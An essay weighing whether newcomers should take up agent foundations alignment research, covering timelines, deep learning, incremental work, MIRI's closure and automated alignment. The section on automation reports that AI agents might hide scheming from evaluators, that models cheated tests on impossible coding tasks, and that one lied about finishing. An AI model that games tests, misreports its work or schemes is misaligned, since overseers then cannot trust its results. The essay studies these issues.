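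A small chance of having enough time can still justify the work if few others are doing it. Suppose a newcomer thinks there is a 10% chance that theory will have enough time, and that it is useless otherwise. On McAleese's 2025 count, one more person would make agent foundations about 12% larger and the rest of technical AI safety about 0.2% larger. If 1% growth in either were equally valuable given enough time, the newcomer would do about seven times as much good in agent foundations as in the rest of the field. That assumption is very generous to agent foundations, because it treats the work of eight people as worth as much as that of six hundred. Even so, a newcomer can't decide from timelines alone and also needs a view on how promising the research is.

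Supporters also argue that people don't have to finish the work themselves. One reader who objected to the closure of MIRI's team wanted the research to be ready in case AI systems became able to help with it. If AI can do decades of theory in months, a newcomer only needs to make a good start. But that start has to cover something AI does badly, or the AI could quickly redo it. AI that speeds up alignment theory may also speed up work on more capable AI. The supporter who disagreed with Yudkowsky expected AI to help both about equally, and concluded that this would be a net loss for safety.

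A halt to AI development would give theorists more time. The same supporter also imagined a milder scenario, in which regulation, limited deployment and human oversight keep roughly human-level AI under control for a decade or two. Those measures would not be enough to control superintelligence, but theory started now might be ready by the time people needed it. For a newcomer who expects neither a halt nor a slow transition, however, the timelines argument is a good reason to do something else.

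### Intelligence without a theory of it

In the June 2026 discussion of *PSA*, one participant argued that deep learning had left abstract alignment theory without an obvious role. People used to assume that human-level AI would require fundamental insights into intelligence, and hoped the same insights would show them how to steer it. Instead, companies built very capable AI by trial and error, with enormous amounts of data and computing power. The participant concluded that people would align AI in the same way, by asking narrow questions such as whether a model's written reasoning reveals that it is misbehaving.

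Soares had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the same possibility, because an AI that people built without understanding it might have goals they never intended. So the success of deep learning does not refute MIRI's case for theory. But companies are unlikely to abandon a method that works so well, which leaves theorists with the most ambitious aim that Rice and Manheim described, a theory that also covers AI that other people train.

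Christiano disputed the participant's account of the history. He said many people in theoretical alignment had long believed that language models could scale to human-level AI. About ten years earlier, he had argued that a large neural network might reproduce fast human thinking, and that developers could connect it to simple mechanisms such as memory and train the whole system by reinforcement learning. He thought aligning this kind of "prosaic" AI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research. ARC's theory is meant for neural networks, so he thought it was clear how to use it.

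He also suggested that theory might lose its appeal without having failed. As AI improves, the problems of existing models come to resemble the long-term problems that worry researchers, so incremental work on those models looks more exciting.

Christiano's reply defends ARC's work well but does little to defend work on tiling or embedded agency. Ngo (2026) makes a case that covers both in *What just happened?*, a series of essays on the history of alignment research. Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, grants that, as Christiano predicted, human-level AI has come much closer without people learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. But he thinks Christiano and MIRI both valued an understanding of intelligence mainly as a way to build aligned AI from scratch. He is excited about agent foundations because people could also use that understanding to align an AI they had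 built without it.

This is a coherent position, but someone still has to show how engineers could use a theorem about idealised agents to decide what to change in a neural network. One critic of Wentworth's essay doubted that anyone could, and called agent foundations "a castle in the clouds". The critic complained that its theorists sometimes assume infinite computing power, or a strict boundary between an agent's decisions and the outside world. Someone replied that machine-learning theorists use similar idealisations, such as when they prove that neural networks can approximate any function. They added that agent foundations researchers were the ones trying to remove the boundary, through their work on embedded agency.

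The two sides also disagreed about whether a superintelligence would behave like a collection of heuristics (rules of thumb). If it does, as some of today's models seem to, theories of tidy agents may never apply. The field's defender expected a system that reflects on and improves itself to outgrow its heuristics. In that case the theory might fit superintelligence better than it fits any model people can test now.

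Participants in the June discussion also argued about whether technology usually comes before theory. One said that nearly every science since the eighteenth century had grown out of trial and error guided by a narrow understanding. The British, for example, fired about 300 rockets at Copenhagen in 1807, a century before the main theoretical work on rocketry. Others cited general relativity and nuclear reactors as counterexamples. Physicists knew what to measure and had invented control rods before any reactor could sustain a chain reaction, although they needed experiments to get the numbers.

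The most useful example was canning. People learned to preserve food in sealed containers without germ theory, but someone who has never heard of germs might not think of boiling the can on the first try. Theory is therefore most valuable when people can't risk many failures. Another participant noted that the explosion that destroyed Alfred Nobel's laboratory killed only five people. A newcomer can reasonably infer from deep learning that theory is optional only if they expect to get several attempts at aligning superintelligence.

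### Other work that might also help

A newcomer who cares about superintelligence has little reason to choose agent foundations if easier work helps just as much. Christiano thinks incremental work does help, because he expects many of the techniques and lessons from aligning existing models to remain important for more powerful ones. His examples include methods for supervising AI at scale, research on how honesty or cheating generalises, and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. When asked for the best way to work on alignment, he says he might suggest deliberately creating misaligned models to study, because better scientific understanding and measurement could plausibly be most of what matters.

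Much of this research aims to align AI that is only slightly superhuman, and then continue from there. Christiano calls this "building the plane as we fly it". He has spent a lot of time with people who dismiss such work and finds their standard arguments unpersuasive. His opinion carries some weight because he co-wrote several agent foundations papers and now runs a theory organisation. But in the June discussion he mostly states his conclusion rather than his reasons, and he concedes there is a real chance incremental methods will break down.

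Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) gives the example of a future model, "GPT-7", that designs an even more advanced AI, with hundreds of thousands of lines of code and ideas far beyond current research. GPT-7 also proposes a way to align the new system, but the proposal is too complex for humans to evaluate. People could ask GPT-7 whether it will work, but they would not know whether the answer was honest. Aschenbrenner thought the incremental approach was the closest thing anyone had to a plausible plan, and was embarrassed that nobody had a better one.

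One participant in the June discussion preferred theory even though it probably won't work, because they expected the empirical approach to kill everyone. Someone replied that humanity can delay superintelligence only for a limited time, so empirical work is the only realistic way forward. The first participant admitted that this was a judgement call and that they had no clear argument either way.

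Ngo has a different objection to incremental work, which is that some of it made AI more capable. He traces ChatGPT back to two earlier OpenAI projects:

- InstructGPT trained a language model on people's judgements of its answers.
- WebGPT let a model search the internet. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined it, partly because a model that can look things up might be more honest.

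ChatGPT then brought many billions of dollars into AI. Christiano, who worked on the method of training models on human judgements, thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good dialogue instead. Ngo doubts this, because OpenAI's raters preferred a small model trained on human judgements to one more than a hundred times its size.

Ngo complains that researchers who meant to advance alignment ahead of capabilities mostly did the reverse, though he isn't confident that faster AI progress has been bad for the world. He considers agent foundations the only part of alignment that is reliably good to promote in general. That may be too generous, since one sympathetic reader of the 2023 defence had kept several agent foundations ideas private for over a year in case they helped people build more capable AI.

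Ngo's history is a reason to be careful about empirical work, especially at an AI company. But a newcomer can accept that history and still study deliberately misaligned models, which seems much less likely to produce the next ChatGPT. Substitution is one of the better reasons to decline, particularly for people whose skills suit experiments. It is weaker for mathematicians, who would give up less by choosing theory.

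### What the research had produced

Aschenbrenner was sceptical of abstract theory because of the history of deep learning. Nearly all progress had come from experiments, often through "dumb hacks and intuitions", and he expected the same of alignment. He was also sceptical of ARC, whose research he described as an attempt to solve alignment with "galaxy-brained math proofs". He wanted researchers to think carefully about which methods might work for superhuman AI and then test those methods on existing models. He liked one paper on detecting, without human supervision, whether a model was being honest.

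In the same essay, however, he argued that alignment's slow progress was almost no evidence that the problem was intractable. All the effort put into alignment by then would not have been enough to build GPT-4, let alone human-level AI, so nobody should have expected it to solve alignment. The same argument could be made for agent foundations, which had only 18 full-time researchers at its peak, by McAleese's count.

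The opening essay of *What just happened?* gives a more positive account. Ngo lists several results that he thinks contain very deep insights, including work by Yudkowsky and Wei Dai on decision theory and the use of Löb's theorem to show how programs can cooperate. He also praises the probabilistic logic that Christiano and others developed with MIRI to get around Tarski's theorem about truth. A logic professor told him the result was groundbreaking and belonged in every logic textbook.

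Ngo admits that nobody has yet built on the decision theory or the cooperation result in ways that make their depth obvious. That is a serious gap for a newcomer who wants to help align AI, because a result can be excellent logic and still have no effect on alignment. One of the field's early contributors, whom the paper on cooperation cites for its main result, commented that agent foundations seems to have little connection to the AIs that companies are building now, and described it as "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy.

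Another commenter expected intelligence to be too complicated for good theories like those in physics, and thought that even studying human intelligence more closely would be more relevant. Someone replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin. A subject may look messy because it is messy or because people don't understand it yet, and it is hard for the people studying it to tell which. The same person conceded that some fields have stayed messy. Another defender added that only a few people have seriously tried to find a physics-like theory of intelligence, while far more effort has gone into deep learning.

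Duncan Sabien of MIRI, speaking for himself and not for the organisation, also defended the agent foundations team's record in a comment on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser. He said the team felt like "a slam dunk at the time". He thought it had produced a lot of good research and that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. He said a later, larger research push had led to essentially nothing, although he still considered that push the right bet.

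Sabien's claim is about influence, which is easier to establish than usefulness. The supporter who wrote in 2023 went a little further, arguing that many machine-learning safety programmes study problems that foundational researchers identified years earlier. If so, the field has been better at finding problems than at solving them.

A newcomer also had to decide which theorists to follow. One commenter on Wentworth's essay noted that theorists often disagree about what the hard parts of alignment are, and that Christiano once listed 27 points of disagreement with Yudkowsky. Most theorists must therefore be wrong about something important. Many of the leading research programmes of 2018 had made little progress, and the commenter guessed that sticking with doomed approaches had done as much damage as choosing easy ones. This seems a fair reason to hesitate before committing a career to somebody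 else's programme. It is a weaker reason to avoid the subject entirely, because a field in which most people are wrong needs people with new ideas.

### If AI can do the mathematics

AI systems can now prove major theorems, and proving theorems is a large part of agent foundations. A graduate who spends five years learning to prove theorems may find that AI does it better. Some researchers already rely heavily on AI. Demski, quoted by AFFINE, says that Anthropic's Claude 4.8 passed a tipping point for him, and that he can now "just keep going and keep making progress".

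Resolution thinks automation makes theory more valuable, and wants to use theory to filter machine-generated research. Its founders write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". They still want experiments, because even a formal proof will leave some doubt about real systems. They also plan to collect data on how experienced researchers choose problems, so that models can learn to choose them too.

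All of this may help alignment theory without helping newcomers. Resolution said at its launch that it did not plan to recruit people who still needed substantial mentorship. It worried that it might unintentionally reduce their opportunities. It wants the wider field to create something like postdoctoral positions for younger researchers, because new ideas will be especially valuable if automation works.

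AFFINE expects people who can find the right questions to stay scarce, and agent foundations especially needs them. It also points out that people find it very hard to evaluate intellectual work they could not do themselves, even when they can trust the AI that did it. AFFINE trains people for this role, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but other researchers have argued for a similar one in more detail.

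*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps show that the next is safe. Agent 0 gathers evidence that Agent 1 is not scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden goal. Agent 1 then does the same for Agent 2, and so on up to superintelligence. At each step, people or AIs use the research to estimate the probability that the next agent is not scheming. The paper argues that this estimate could be badly wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage the research.

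Some researchers distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. Proving a theorem is crisp because experts can agree on whether the proof is correct. Deciding what an experiment implies about alignment is fuzzy, since there is no clear standard for judging the answer and reasonable experts may disagree. Alignment research involves many fuzzy tasks because nobody can safely give a superintelligence the chance to cause a disaster and see whether it does. Researchers have to test something else, such as honesty in an evaluation, and then judge how much they can infer from the result.

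Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent initially seems as likely to be scheming as not, and that each of ten reassuring papers halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI models work, and there is still a 20% chance that this theory is wrong and the papers provide no evidence, the probability is about 10%. That is a hundred times higher, even though no individual paper contains a mistake.

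Human researchers have these problems too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be worse with AI. Developers train models to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones that people don't notice. AI may also make mistakes that no human would, such as naming a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested for scheming. Agents with the same training are also likely to have the same blind spots.

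Models released in the first half of 2026 already made many errors on difficult work, though people could usually catch them. When given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples.

Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train agents for fuzzy tasks. Developers could train them on similar tasks that are easier to grade and hope the skill carries over, but they can't measure whether it does without grading the real task. Or they could break a hard judgement into easier parts, as in debate, but some of those parts would still need judgement, and existing methods don't properly handle pieces of evidence that share the same weaknesses.

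Irving and Jacob Pfau, two of this paper's four researchers, also helped found Resolution, so Resolution's optimism and these warnings come partly from the same people. Resolution cites the paper and says it is not confident that automation will work in time.

The paper supports more work on theory, but mostly on how AI models learn and how people can supervise them, not on agent foundations. Its distinction between crisp and fuzzy work still helps a newcomer judge which skills will last. A proof about tiling is crisp because a computer can check it, but whether the theorem helps us decide when to trust an AI is a fuzzy question. Automation is therefore a good reason not to train mainly as a prover of theorems, but a weaker reason, at least for now, for people who are good at choosing definitions to avoid the field. Resolution's founders think that anyone who believes in human-level AI has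 to accept that machines can learn to choose definitions well too.

### How MIRI's pessimism spread

People may also have turned away because MIRI did. Kosoy, whose research programme MIRI used to support, commented on Wentworth's essay that she thought MIRI's declaration of defeat had put many people off every similar approach. She also wrote that extreme pessimism saps motivation and leads people to think that if MIRI is right they are doomed anyway, so they might as well assume it is wrong. They may then assume that alignment is easier than MIRI believes, which makes incremental work look more attractive.

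Kosoy was describing her impression of the field and offered no survey or count of the people who had reacted this way. But at least one person made the inference openly in another online discussion. This person noted that MIRI had plenty of money and had been the first to fund AI safety research, yet its leaders no longer thought technical safety research was worth funding. The person argued that the leaders' judgement deserved some weight, given their experience and track record.

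Another participant agreed with MIRI about the work it had funded but did not apply that judgment to all agent foundations research. The participant was optimistic about several newer lines of theory, including natural abstractions and research on agents with incomplete preferences. As far as they knew, Yudkowsky and Soares had not been considering most of these. They also advised people to argue for the position itself instead of citing an organisation they trusted.

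MIRI's judgement is still some evidence about the research, because Soares and Yudkowsky knew the work unusually well and lost hope even though they had strong reasons to want it to succeed. But MIRI explained the closure by saying that the research was too slow relative to AI progress, which doesn't imply that the ideas were wrong. Yudkowsky may even have lost hope before many of the results existed. One commenter on *What just happened?* recalled an interview in which he said "I did my crying in 2015", and took this to mean that he had lost hope around the time OpenAI was founded. If so, the main cause was the race to build AI rather than disappointing research results.

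Kosoy thinks MIRI's own failings also held the research back. She credits it with important progress, but says it was something of an echo chamber, paid too little attention to earlier research and was poorly organised. A different group might therefore have made more progress on the same research problems.

MIRI's pessimism about agent foundations was no reason to switch to incremental work, because its leaders thought most other alignment research was even less promising. The number of people who left or stayed away also adds little to the evidence against agent foundations. If a hundred newcomers stayed away because Soares and Yudkowsky had given up, their choices reflect only those two people's judgement.
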